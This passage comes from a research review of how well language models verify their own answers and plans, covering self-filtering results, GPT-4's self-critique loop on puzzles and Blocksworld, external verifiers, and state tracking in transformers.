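| GSM8K | justification, then yes/no | 76.4%, +2.4 | 81.7%, +2.5 |
| Natural Questions | single word | 29.1%, +0.8 | 41.5%, +0.3 |
| Sudoku | reasoning, then verdict | 2.1%, −0.1 | 8.8%, +17.0 |

On Natural Questions, the gap was negative or below one point for every model. Song and colleagues used only the single-word judge there, so they didn't test whether a judge that reasons first could do better. But gains appeared with the same kind of single-word judge on GSM8K, so the format alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The Natural Questions result concerns a model's own answers, so it doesn't contradict the later finding by Davidson and colleagues that models can confirm facts they can't yet produce.

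Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B on sudoku, from 8.8% to 25.8%. If all puzzles were equally hard, the filtering formula would imply that the judge accepted right solutions about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. The same calculation for the yes/no judge on GSM8K gives a ratio of only 1.2. That ratio understates how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones on GSM8K, because no judge can help on questions where nearly all of a model's answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but the difference between the two tasks is still large for a single model.

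Few other models gained on sudoku. Llama-3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2% and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0% to 3.3%. Llama-3 70B fell from 1.6% to 0.8%, and for Llama-2 70B the filter removed essentially every right answer. Large size was necessary for a gain in these experiments but not sufficient.

Song and colleagues found this surprising because most of the same models could improve on GSM8K, where checking seems to have less of an advantage over solving. They suggest that checking a sudoku, though simpler than solving it, still takes some reasoning and planning, even with explicit instructions. Checking mathematics takes reasoning too, but the models' training data probably included examples of it and few or none of checking sudokus. A small model would then lack both practice at checking sudokus and the general ability to check them without practice. They describe this analysis as mostly after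 the fact, and they could not test it because they had no access to the training data.

Low accuracy also explains some of the pattern, though not the negative gaps. A model that solves 1% of the puzzles would reach only 3.5% with a judge as good as Qwen-2 72B's, so the judge could be good even if the gap is only two or three points. As with the Game of 24, the argument from complexity theory adds little, because there are only 288 ways to fill a 4-by-4 grid correctly.

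All these gaps come from a single round of filtering, and they nearly disappear after two or three rounds in which the model also trains on the answers it kept.

### Why the two studies differ on word problems

Jiang et al. and Song et al. tested five of the same base models on GSM8K, so we can compare their results. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Base model | Jiang: one pick out of four | Song: yes/no filter | Song: tournament |
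|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | +4.0 | +5.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | +2.7 | +4.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +3.9 | +2.0 |

The number of candidates probably matters little. With the judge and generator from the earlier example, picking an answer the judge accepts from four candidates reaches 61%, and filtering an unlimited number of candidates reaches only 64%.

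Noise matters more, because Jiang and colleagues scored one random and one picked answer per question, while Song and colleagues averaged over 128, which makes gains of two or three points much easier to detect. For Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B, the two studies are compatible because both found a gain, but it was too small for Jiang's test to detect reliably.

Noise is unlikely to explain the six-point difference for Llama-3 8B, which must come from how the model judged. Song's judge reads one solution at a time and answers yes or no. Jiang's reads four solutions in one prompt and picks one by number, which may be hard for a small base model, and an unreadable choice counts as choosing the worst candidate. However, Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring each candidate separately and found little difference.

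Song and colleagues tried several thresholds for their scores and reported the ones that worked best, which favours a positive result. But all five models in the table showed gains with the yes/no judge, which has no threshold to tune.

Results also depend on which models a study includes. Nine of Jiang's 14 models had training beyond text prediction, and the two largest losses on GSM8K were 5.5 points for Llama-2 13B chat and 5.9 for Llama-2 70B chat. Song and colleagues left such models out of their main experiments and got noisier results from the few they tested. The studies therefore disagree less than their headline claims suggest. A 2024 model could usually gain a few points on word problems by judging many answers one by one, but often gained nothing measurable from choosing once among four.

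### Larger comparisons from 2025

Newer models seem to gain even less from judging themselves. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, sudoku, 3-SAT, matrix multiplication, and science and general-knowledge questions. The models judged their own answers and those of related and unrelated models. The paper measures the gain from filtering over a whole benchmark.

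Self-verification gave little gain on any task. Mathematical and logical tasks showed consistently higher gains than the others, but mainly when a different model was judging. Pooling all questions can inflate such gains, as described earlier, so the measure is unlikely to explain why the gains from self-verification were small.

This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gap grew with the computation used to train a model. Lu and colleagues point out that Song's models were older. In their own data, too, the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more from self-verification than the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They suspect that the newer models already check their work while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families. Such phrases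 don't prove that a model checked anything, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Tasks also differ in difficulty as well as kind. Qwen-2 72B was right on 82% of GSM8K answers and 9% of sudokus, so comparing the two changes both the kind of task and its difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated these by grouping problems by difficulty, measured by how often 15 models solved them. It covered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems, and used all 15 models as both generators and judges.

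In all three domains, judges accepted more of the right answers as the problems got easier, but showed no clear trend in how well they rejected wrong ones. They accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from stronger generators. Song and colleagues had seen a related effect when they paired different Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models, where the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator.

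Some of the apparent difference between tasks may thus come from how difficult they are, or from how convincing the generator's mistakes are. Zhou and colleagues used only questions with a definite answer and no puzzles whose solutions can be checked mechanically, so their results don't show how much of the sudoku gain these factors would explain.

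## Checking puzzles and plans that have a mechanical test

When a short program can check an answer, researchers can count a judge's mistakes exactly and compare it with a judge that makes none. Stechly and colleagues did this with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on four tasks. They wanted tasks with an unlimited supply of new instances, to lower the chance that GPT-4 had seen the solutions in training, and with many possible answers to each instance, because a model with 15 guesses could otherwise find a right answer by elimination.

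### The four tasks and their checkers

The Game of 24 puzzles came from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and GPT-4 was tested on puzzles 901 to 1,000. The checking program evaluates GPT-4's expression with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and rejects it if the value isn't 24 or if its numbers differ from the four given.

For graph colouring, Stechly and colleagues generated 100 small random graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines. The prompt lists every line and gives the smallest number of colours needed. One example has 14 points and 17 lines and needs three colours. A program checks that the two ends of every line have different colours. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems, includes a similar checker whose running time grows in proportion to the number of points and lines. It also tests whether a colouring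 uses more colours than necessary, which is quick only because the minimum is already known, and finding the minimum is a hard problem.

Blocksworld is a standard test in automated planning. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a plan is a list of moves that turns one arrangement into another. The four moves are picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. Each move has preconditions. For example, to pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top of it. A program called VAL follows the plan move by move, checks each precondition, and then checks that the final arrangement meets the goal.

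Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but obscures the names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block with nothing on it has "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block that stands on another "craves" it. VAL checks plans the same way in both versions.

### Fifteen rounds of proposing and judging

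In the self-judging loop, GPT-4 proposes an answer, then gets a second prompt in which it judges whether that answer is correct and, if not, what is wrong. If GPT-4 accepts the answer, the run stops. Otherwise, it tries again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. The loop allows up to 15 rounds, and if GPT-4 never accepts an answer, the last one counts.

In other runs, a sound verifier judged the answers. Its feedback to GPT-4 stated only that an answer was wrong, also identified the first error, or listed all errors. Finally, Stechly and colleagues removed both the feedback and the record of earlier attempts, and resent the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table shows the percentage of 100 instances solved under each arrangement.

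| Arrangement | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, yes/no feedback | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
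| Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Stechly and colleagues report that performance collapsed on most of their tasks when the model judged its own answers. With 100 instances per task, the drop is clear only for graph colouring, where accuracy fell 14 points. Accuracy fell by two instances on the Game of 24 and four on Mystery Blocksworld, which could be chance. On Blocksworld it rose 15 points.

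The sound verifier helped on every task, which was almost guaranteed because it accepts any correct first answer. Fresh attempts kept most or all of the gain without any critique, so the critiques and the record of past failures can't have contributed much on three of the four tasks. Fresh attempts also take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. Taking the most common of 15 answers gave no real gain, presumably in part because correct answers are split among many solutions when a puzzle has more than one.

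Blocksworld is the exception, because naming the first error there raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 fresh attempts reached. This contradicts the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, in which Stechly and colleagues wrote that the content of critique doesn't matter to performance. They left that claim out of the final abstract.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, k fresh attempts would solve a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of the instances. For graph colouring, with p = 0.16 and k = 15, that share would be 93%, but GPT-4 solved only 40%. Its correct answers must therefore be concentrated on some graphs, while on others it rarely or never produces one.

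### GPT-4's error rates as a judge

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4's judging separately. They gave it correct answers, answers with a single mistake, random answers and some of its own answers, and compared its verdicts with the program's. The last column gives the score a judge would get by calling every answer wrong.

| Task | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy | Always "wrong" |
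|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The accuracy in the Blocksworld row doesn't match its error rates. Those rates come from 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections in 500 verdicts, which would give an accuracy of 82.4%.

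On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 was little different from a judge that rejects everything. It accepted 30 of 500 colourings and 5 of 500 Mystery plans. On colourings, it accepted 4.2% of the right ones and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so the filter formula gives

0.16 × 0.042 / (0.16 × 0.042 + 0.84 × 0.065) ≈ 0.11.

Filtering would lower accuracy from 16% to about 11%. The difference between the two acceptance rates is small and may be chance, in which case filtering would have no effect. Either way, filtering can't explain a fall to 2%, so the loop's later attempts must have been much worse than its first ones. Stechly and colleagues likewise say that the system rejects most answers and then runs out of time on later, worse ones. GPT-4 wrote those later answers in response to its own criticism, which was often false.

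On Blocksworld, the pooled rates predict 75% accuracy among accepted plans, but accuracy in the loop was 55%. The shortfall is partly due to which wrong plans GPT-4 had to judge. Stechly and colleagues report that it accepted none of 100 random plans, 2 of 100 plans that were executable but missed the goal, and 17 of the 45 wrong plans it had written itself. This fits the prediction that a model judges its own mistakes less well than those of other people or a random generator. With GPT-4's acceptance rates on its own plans, the formula gives 63%. In an earlier workshop paper, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-Critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam et al. had also found that GPT-4 accepted a notable number of wrong plans.

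### The missing gain on the Game of 24

The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. GPT-4 accepted 79% of right expressions and 10% of wrong ones. If 5% of the expressions it proposes are right (p = 0.05), the filter formula predicts that 29% of those it accepts would be right, but the loop solved 3% of puzzles. The prediction is lower if GPT-4's right answers are clustered in a few puzzles, but not by enough to explain the gap. If they all came from three puzzles in ten, which roughly matches the 28% that fresh attempts solved, the loop should still have solved about 18%.

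Part of the answer is again that GPT-4 judged its own expressions less accurately. It was right about only 71 of 100. The published counts allow at most four false rejections among the 29 errors, so at least 25 were false acceptances. Its false acceptance rate on its own expressions was therefore at least 25%, compared with 10.4% over the whole test. Using a rate of 28% in the same calculation lowers the prediction to about 11%, which is still too high for chance to explain the difference.

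The prompts in the appendix suggest two further causes. The printed checking prompt asks whether the expression "uses only the given numbers" but doesn't list them, so a judge with that prompt can check only the value and would accept the 6 / (1 / 4) of the earlier example. For the separate test of judging, the appendix describes a correct expression as one that equals 24. If the test followed that definition, it counted answers with the wrong numbers as right, although the loop counted them as wrong, and it understated the damage.

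The other cause is incorrect feedback. For the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, GPT-4's critique gave (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 as the correct expression, which equals 53. A generator that follows such feedback will do worse than one that starts over.

Stechly and colleagues then reran the loop with a checking prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. This prompt did list the four numbers. The table compares the two prompts.

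| Task | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% → 0.2% | 20.7% → 4.3% | 3% → 32% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% → 10.7% | 95.8% → 60.2% | 2% → 0% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% → 7.6% | 15.5% → 23.9% | 55% → 53% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% → 3.2% | 97.1% → 72.8% | 0% → 5% |

GPT-4 became an almost perfect judge on the Game of 24, and the loop scored within a few points of the loop with a sound verifier. The reasoning took 17 times as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes), which more than doubled the cost of checking. Because the new prompt added both the numbers and the reasoning, the experiment can't separate their effects. The cause of the original loss therefore remains uncertain, although the incomplete prompt and GPT-4's leniency towards its own answers probably account for much of it.

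The graph colouring result with reasoning is harder to explain. Given the judge's new error rates, about 41% of the colourings it accepted should have been right, but the loop solved none. If the first attempts were as good as before, about 16 of them were right, and the judge should have accepted around six immediately. Something in the loop must have worked differently from the separate test. Stechly and colleagues say only that reasoning helped much less on the other tasks than on the Game of 24.

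### Invented lines and preconditions

When GPT-4 critiqued graph colourings, its most common error was to claim that a line joined two points of the same colour when none did. It made this error on 72 of the 100 correct colourings that Stechly and colleagues had built, and it misstated the colour of a point on 29. It never referred to a point that didn't exist.

Stechly and colleagues print a full run on the 14-point example. The first colouring broke the rule on three lines: 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13. GPT-4's critique flagged 9–11 and a line that doesn't exist, 0–3, but missed the other two errors. GPT-4 still correctly rejected the colouring, as it often did when there were many errors, though even a careless judge will reject colourings like these.

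In arithmetic, too, GPT-4 often reached the right verdict from a wrong calculation, because almost any wrong value also leads to the verdict "not 24". Its verdicts on random Game of 24 expressions were right 95.5% of the time, but it calculated the value correctly for only 48.8% of them. When the prompt asked only for the value, without mentioning the target, GPT-4 got 60.3% right.

Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check plans by naming the first impossible move and the precondition that failed. It rejected 25 of the 40 impossible Blocksworld plans that it had written, but never gave the right reason. In one run, it rejected a plan because the blue block was supposedly on the yellow one, when it was on the red one. The plan did fail, but two moves later, when it called for picking up the red block from under the others. Two rounds after that, GPT-4 accepted a plan that met only one of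 the three goals. In a Mystery Blocksworld run, it rejected the opening move, wrongly claiming that the starting conditions did not include "Province object b". The first real error was in the third move.

In a system that uses critiques, a yes/no verdict can be right by luck even when the reason given for it is wrong. A generator that follows that reason will try to repair something that wasn't broken.

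### Is it approximate retrieval?

Stechly and colleagues doubt that a language model carries out a checking procedure. They think its behaviour is better described as approximate retrieval, meaning that it produces text resembling its training data. On this view, the argument from complexity theory is irrelevant to language models.

Their best evidence is the comparison between the two versions of Blocksworld. The rules have the same structure, each check takes the same number of steps, and the prompt contains everything the judge needs. Yet the false rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 97.1% when the words changed. Neither the amount of search nor the length of the check can explain that rise, but familiarity with the words can. However, a model that does follow a checking procedure could also do worse with unfamiliar words, because having to look up the meaning of "feast" at every move gives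 it more chances to make a mistake. The result is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording than it is of what GPT-4 was doing instead of checking.

The Game of 24 results count against a strong version of the retrieval view. When allowed to reason, GPT-4 correctly judged 98.8% of 4,100 expressions, many of them random, and they can't all have been in its training data. The view also doesn't explain why GPT-4 would reject nearly every colouring instead of accepting nearly every one. The prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to point out which same-coloured points share a line if the answer was wrong.

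A second objection comes from Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which GPT-4 proposes partial solutions to the Game of 24 and rates how promising they are, while a program runs the search. It solved 74% of the same 100 puzzles, which suggests that GPT-4 can usefully judge its own work. Stechly and colleagues reply that the method cost as much per puzzle as about 150 ordinary attempts, and that 150 attempts with a sound verifier solved 70%. They attribute the method's success to the search algorithm, which spares the model from composing whole solutions. Their point about cost is fair, but their comparison used a perfect checker, while Tree of Thoughts relied on GPT-4's own ratings to decide which partial solutions to pursue. So the ratings probably helped.

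Stechly and colleagues argue that their tasks are fundamental, because any other reasoning task must contain parts that need the same abilities. But all their evidence comes from one model, and results differ even among puzzles with a mechanical test. Qwen-2 72B, for example, gained a lot from filtering on sudoku.

### Pairing models with sound verifiers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models can neither plan nor verify their own plans unaided, but are useful as broad, approximate sources of knowledge. They propose LLM-Modulo systems, in which external verifiers test a model's proposals and send back what they find. Stechly and colleagues' loop with VAL is a simple example.

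The case for using a sound verifier on puzzles is strong. It beat GPT-4's own judging in every row of Stechly and colleagues' results, with or without reasoning, and it takes almost no compute. But a verifier can only accept or reject what the generator produces, so accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld stayed at or below 14%. Most real tasks also have no equivalent of VAL. For these, Stechly and colleagues expect a collection of partial critics, each testing the criteria it has access to, with agreement among them used in place of verification. Such a system can accept wrong answers if its list of criteria is incomplete.

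Later systems bring the checker further into the process. *interwhen* (2026) runs it while a reasoning model is still thinking. On the Game of 24, a side prompt extracts the model's current expression, and a program tests its value and the numbers used. If the expression passes, the system notes in the model's reasoning that it is correct and stops the run, which saves computation the model might otherwise spend rechecking a right answer. For graph colouring, *CORE* (2026) uses a checker that returns the conflicting assignments, so that the search can work out what to undo. To isolate the value of the search, its graph experiments replace the language model with an artificial proposer that ranks the right colour first 30% of the time.

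### The same puzzles with newer models

Newer models solve these puzzles far more often, but studies from 2025 and 2026 find some of the same errors. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) tested models not specially trained for reasoning, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On graphs with a valid colouring, errors rose with the size of the problem, and every model's error rate exceeded 60% in at least one setting. The story used to present the problem also affected error rates considerably, much as changing the names did in Blocksworld.

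*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) shows that OpenAI's o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several newer and stronger reasoning models all sometimes relied on lines that the prompt did not contain. This could lead them to declare a colourable graph impossible to colour. Such errors account for a significant share of every model's wrong answers, and for the vast majority in some models. The study had the models solve problems rather than judge finished colourings, so it gives no false rejection rate to compare with GPT-4's 95.8%. But it suggests that GPT-4 had trouble partly because it misread graphs given as lists of lines, which would make both solving and judging harder.

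*CORE* also tests self-correction with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. It compares Self-Refine with a vote that takes the most common of eight answers, on 200 puzzles of each kind. In two sets of runs, Self-Refine solved 75.0% and 76.5% of Game of 24 puzzles, against 78.0% and 79.5% for the vote. Self-Refine did better on Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, with 55.0% against 48.0% and 59.5% against 54.5%. The differences are small for 200 puzzles, but GPT-4 showed the same pattern, gaining from its own judgments on Blocksworld but not on the Game of 24.

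The most detailed recent evidence comes from *ARBOR* (2026), which traces the checks that reasoning models make partway through their own chains of thought on the Game of 24 and other tasks. On the Game of 24, the models approved 57% of the infeasible steps they checked. In fewer than 1% of cases, they rejected a correct solution they had already reached. GPT-4's typical error on colourings and Mystery plans was the opposite, rejecting correct answers.

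Checking a finished expression may be easier than spotting an infeasible step. The finished expression can be checked with a line of arithmetic. If an infeasible step is one that leaves 24 out of reach, spotting it takes a small search through the ways to combine the remaining numbers. Some runs failed even though they had reached a correct solution, and on the Game of 24 these runs spent 64% of their tokens after reaching it. The figure for successful runs was 57%, so even a model that recognises its right answer keeps working for a long time before committing to it.

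## Tracking a changing state when checking a plan

GPT-4 wrongly accepted many of its own Blocksworld plans, and it rejected nearly all correct plans when the words were obscured. It may have lost track of the blocks, or the strange words may have confused it. Experiments that vary the number of steps and the wording separately help distinguish these explanations.

### The steps of a check

Without a program such as VAL, a judge has to carry out the move-by-move check itself. To test each action's preconditions, and the goal at the end, it needs the current state, the list of facts that hold at that moment. An action's effects are the facts that it adds and removes, so after each action the judge updates the state:

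new state = (old state − removed facts) + added facts.

Suppose that a red block stands on a blue one, that the blue block and a yellow one stand on the table, and that the goal is to have blue on yellow. Here is a plan of four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack red from blue | red is on blue, nothing is on red, the hand is empty: all hold | the hand holds red; nothing is on blue or yellow |
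| 2. Stack red on yellow | the hand holds red, nothing is on yellow: both hold | red is on yellow; nothing is on red or blue; the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up blue | blue is on the table, nothing is on it, the hand is empty: all hold | the hand holds blue; red is on yellow |
| 4. Stack blue on yellow | the hand holds blue: holds; nothing is on yellow: fails | |

Action 4 looks harmless because nothing was on yellow at the start, so a judge that forgets what action 2 did to yellow will accept the plan. Putting red on the table in action 2 would fix the plan, but a judge that forgets that action 1 uncovered blue would still reject action 3. In Blocksworld, losing track of a removed fact leads to false acceptance, and losing track of an added fact leads to false rejection. The judge also needs the final state to check whether the plan reaches the goal. The first three actions are all possible,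 but a plan that stopped there would fail because blue would still be in the hand.

### Where counting is enough

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which each position in a text can draw on information from earlier positions. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Sarrof, Du and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained only on short plans can learn to check long ones, giving its verdict immediately, without a chain of thought. They prove that it can for two kinds of planning domain, where a domain is a set of rules like those of Blocksworld.

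In a **delete-free** domain, actions only add facts. A fact holds if it held at the start or if at least one earlier action added it, so the order of the earlier actions doesn't matter.

In a **well-formed** domain, actions can also remove facts, but every effect must really change the state. No permitted action adds a fact that already holds or removes one that doesn't. Additions and removals of any one fact must then alternate, so the sum

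(1 if the fact held at the start, otherwise 0) + additions − removals

is 1 when the fact holds and 0 when it doesn't. Blocksworld meets this condition. In the plan above, "the hand is empty" starts at 1, drops to 0 with action 1 and returns to 1 with action 2, so action 3 is possible. "Nothing is on yellow" starts at 1 and drops to 0 with action 2, so action 4 is impossible. Mistakes in the plan don't undermine the method, because the counts are right up to the first impossible action, and the judge can stop there.

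Sarrof and colleagues use a bag of coloured balls to show when counting fails. The bag starts empty, and each action adds a colour or removes it. In the well-formed version, every action must change what is in the bag, so a judge can check for a colour by subtracting its removals from its additions. "Add red, remove red, add red" gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and red is in the bag. The unrestricted version also allows redundant actions, which do nothing. "Add red, add red, remove red" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but red is gone because the second "add red" had no effect. In this version, the judge has to find the last action that concerned red.

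Conditional effects, which depend on the current state, cause a different problem. In Lights Out, a game on a 5-by-5 grid, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, and the goal is to turn every light off. A light that starts on ends up off only if an odd number of presses affected it, so the judge must know whether that count is odd or even (its parity). A program can do this trivially, but in earlier experiments, transformers tended to fail on parity when sequences were longer than those in training.

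The same game can be written in a well-formed way, with a separate action for each light and each combination of on and off among that light and its neighbours. A corner light has two neighbours, so it needs 2³ = 8 actions, and the whole grid needs 512. The judge then regains its ability to count, probably because each action now names the lights it turns on and off, which gives the judge part of the state it would otherwise have to work out.

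The guarantee assumes idealised training that picks the simplest transformer that gives the right verdict on every input up to length n/2. Once n is large enough, that transformer is also right on every input up to length n. Sarrof and colleagues show that some unrestricted domains, and some with conditional effects, fall outside the class of tasks for which they can prove this. They cite a proof that a restricted kind of transformer can represent a checker for the unrestricted domains, but training on short plans might not lead to it.

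Many practical planning domains are well-formed, which is the favourable case for checking plans. Sarrof and colleagues examined the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition by hand and judged that seven meet this condition.

### Testing the prediction on longer plans

Sarrof and colleagues then trained small transformers with GPT-2's design on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on the longer plans, with the number of objects fixed. In the gripper domain, a robot carries balls between rooms.

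| Domain | Rule | About 140–160 actions | About 160–180 | About 180–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags | redundant actions forbidden | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Bags | redundant actions allowed | 67.1% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Grippers | every effect changes the state | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Grippers | actions only add facts | 100% | 98.3% | 90.1% |

Accuracy was almost perfect on both versions of the bag domain for plans of the lengths used in training, and the difference appeared only on longer plans. Accuracy on the unrestricted version also fell as objects were added, from 80.2% with 13 objects to 66.6% with 15 on plans of exactly 100 actions, while accuracy on the well-formed version stayed above 99%. On Lights Out, accuracy on the version with conditional effects stayed at chance even for the training lengths, while accuracy on the well-formed version was nearly perfect for both short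 and long plans.

The fall to 90.1% on grippers shows that a guarantee about idealised training doesn't ensure perfect accuracy in a real run. The gripper test was also easier than checking an arbitrary plan, because any impossible action came last. A transformer could do well on it without finding a mistake in the middle of a plan.

The theory covers only plan checking by models that don't write out their reasoning. Sarrof and colleagues warn against using it to infer how well transformers generate plans.

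### State tracking in language models

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested state tracking on its own in models trained on ordinary text. In one task, one person holds an apple, another a banana and a third nothing, and they swap what they hold up to ten times. The model must then say what one of them is holding. The table gives accuracy after different numbers of swaps, over 50 sequences. The last row gives the score for ignoring every swap and answering from the starting position.

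| Model | 0 swaps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 100% | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignoring the swaps | 100% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 34% |

All the models answered correctly when nobody swapped, so they understood the question. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance after two swaps, with or without a chain of thought. Llama 3 70B did no better than chance after three swaps when it had to answer directly, but stayed well above chance when it wrote out its reasoning. The dips and recoveries in Llama's accuracy may be noise, because there were only 50 sequences.

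Rezaee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers grew longer as the number of updates rose, both with the instruction to reason (a correlation of 0.91) and without it (0.85). It was probably writing out intermediate steps in both cases, so its scores don't show that it could track the swaps without writing them out.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of update. In a second task, people in a line swapped places, and in a third, switches turned the lights in three rooms on or off. Both questions had two possible answers. Without a chain of thought, Llama 3 70B scored 66% after five swaps and 88% after five switch presses. After ten, it scored 52% and 68%. These switches set a light instead of reversing it, so the answer depends only on the last press that affects the room, as in the unrestricted bag. Finding that press seems to be easier than following a chain of swaps, where each result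 depends on the one before. This is compatible with the failures on bags, which appeared when the plans were longer, or the sets of objects larger, than those in training.

Most models also did better when people in the line moved a number of places left or right instead of swapping. The models often added up one person's moves in a single sum, such as 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, where the order of the moves doesn't matter, as in a well-formed domain.

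### How models keep track internally

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that GPT-2 XL uses to identify which box an object is in after some moves. They replaced parts of the network's internal activity with those from a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed. The heads that mattered most were in the later layers and drew mainly on the last sentence that moved the object. Relying on that sentence is the right method for the unrestricted bag, at least over a few moves. On sequences of invented states and actions, the small models in the study seemed to match patterns without combining the state with the action.

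When each update depends on the previous result, the last sentence alone isn't enough to work out the current state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, and the paper found no evidence that they simulated the rearrangements one by one. Combining a hundred rearrangements this way takes seven rounds. Simulating them in order, one per layer, would take about a hundred layers, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

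As a shortcut, some of the models first worked out whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. These models then seemed to have trouble carrying out the remaining steps reliably. The mechanism a model learned depended heavily on chance and sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. A chain of thought can get around the limit on layers, because the model can write down a state and read it again at the next step.

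### Newer models as plan checkers

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies this in a loop like that of Stechly and colleagues. Its judging prompt defines every action's preconditions and effects, and instructs the model to check the actions in order and give the state that results from each.

On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve on Blocksworld. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict, the loop performed very close to one in which the plan validator VAL did the judging. The model's remaining errors as a judge therefore had little effect on its results.

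GPT-4 had gained only 15 points on Blocksworld from judging itself. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out the state, because Bohnet and colleagues also used different models, a formal planning notation and worked examples in the planning prompt. But they describe writing out the preconditions and how each state follows from the last as essential for consistent checking. None of their models had special training for long reasoning.

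Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested newer models, from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families among others, on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. The models answered directly, with a chain of thought, or as agents that kept notes in files. Huang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, in which each language model has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question has two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

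probability of a right answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other. Two abilities fitted the answers better than one, but prediction accuracy on held-out answers rose only from 84.7% to 86.1%.

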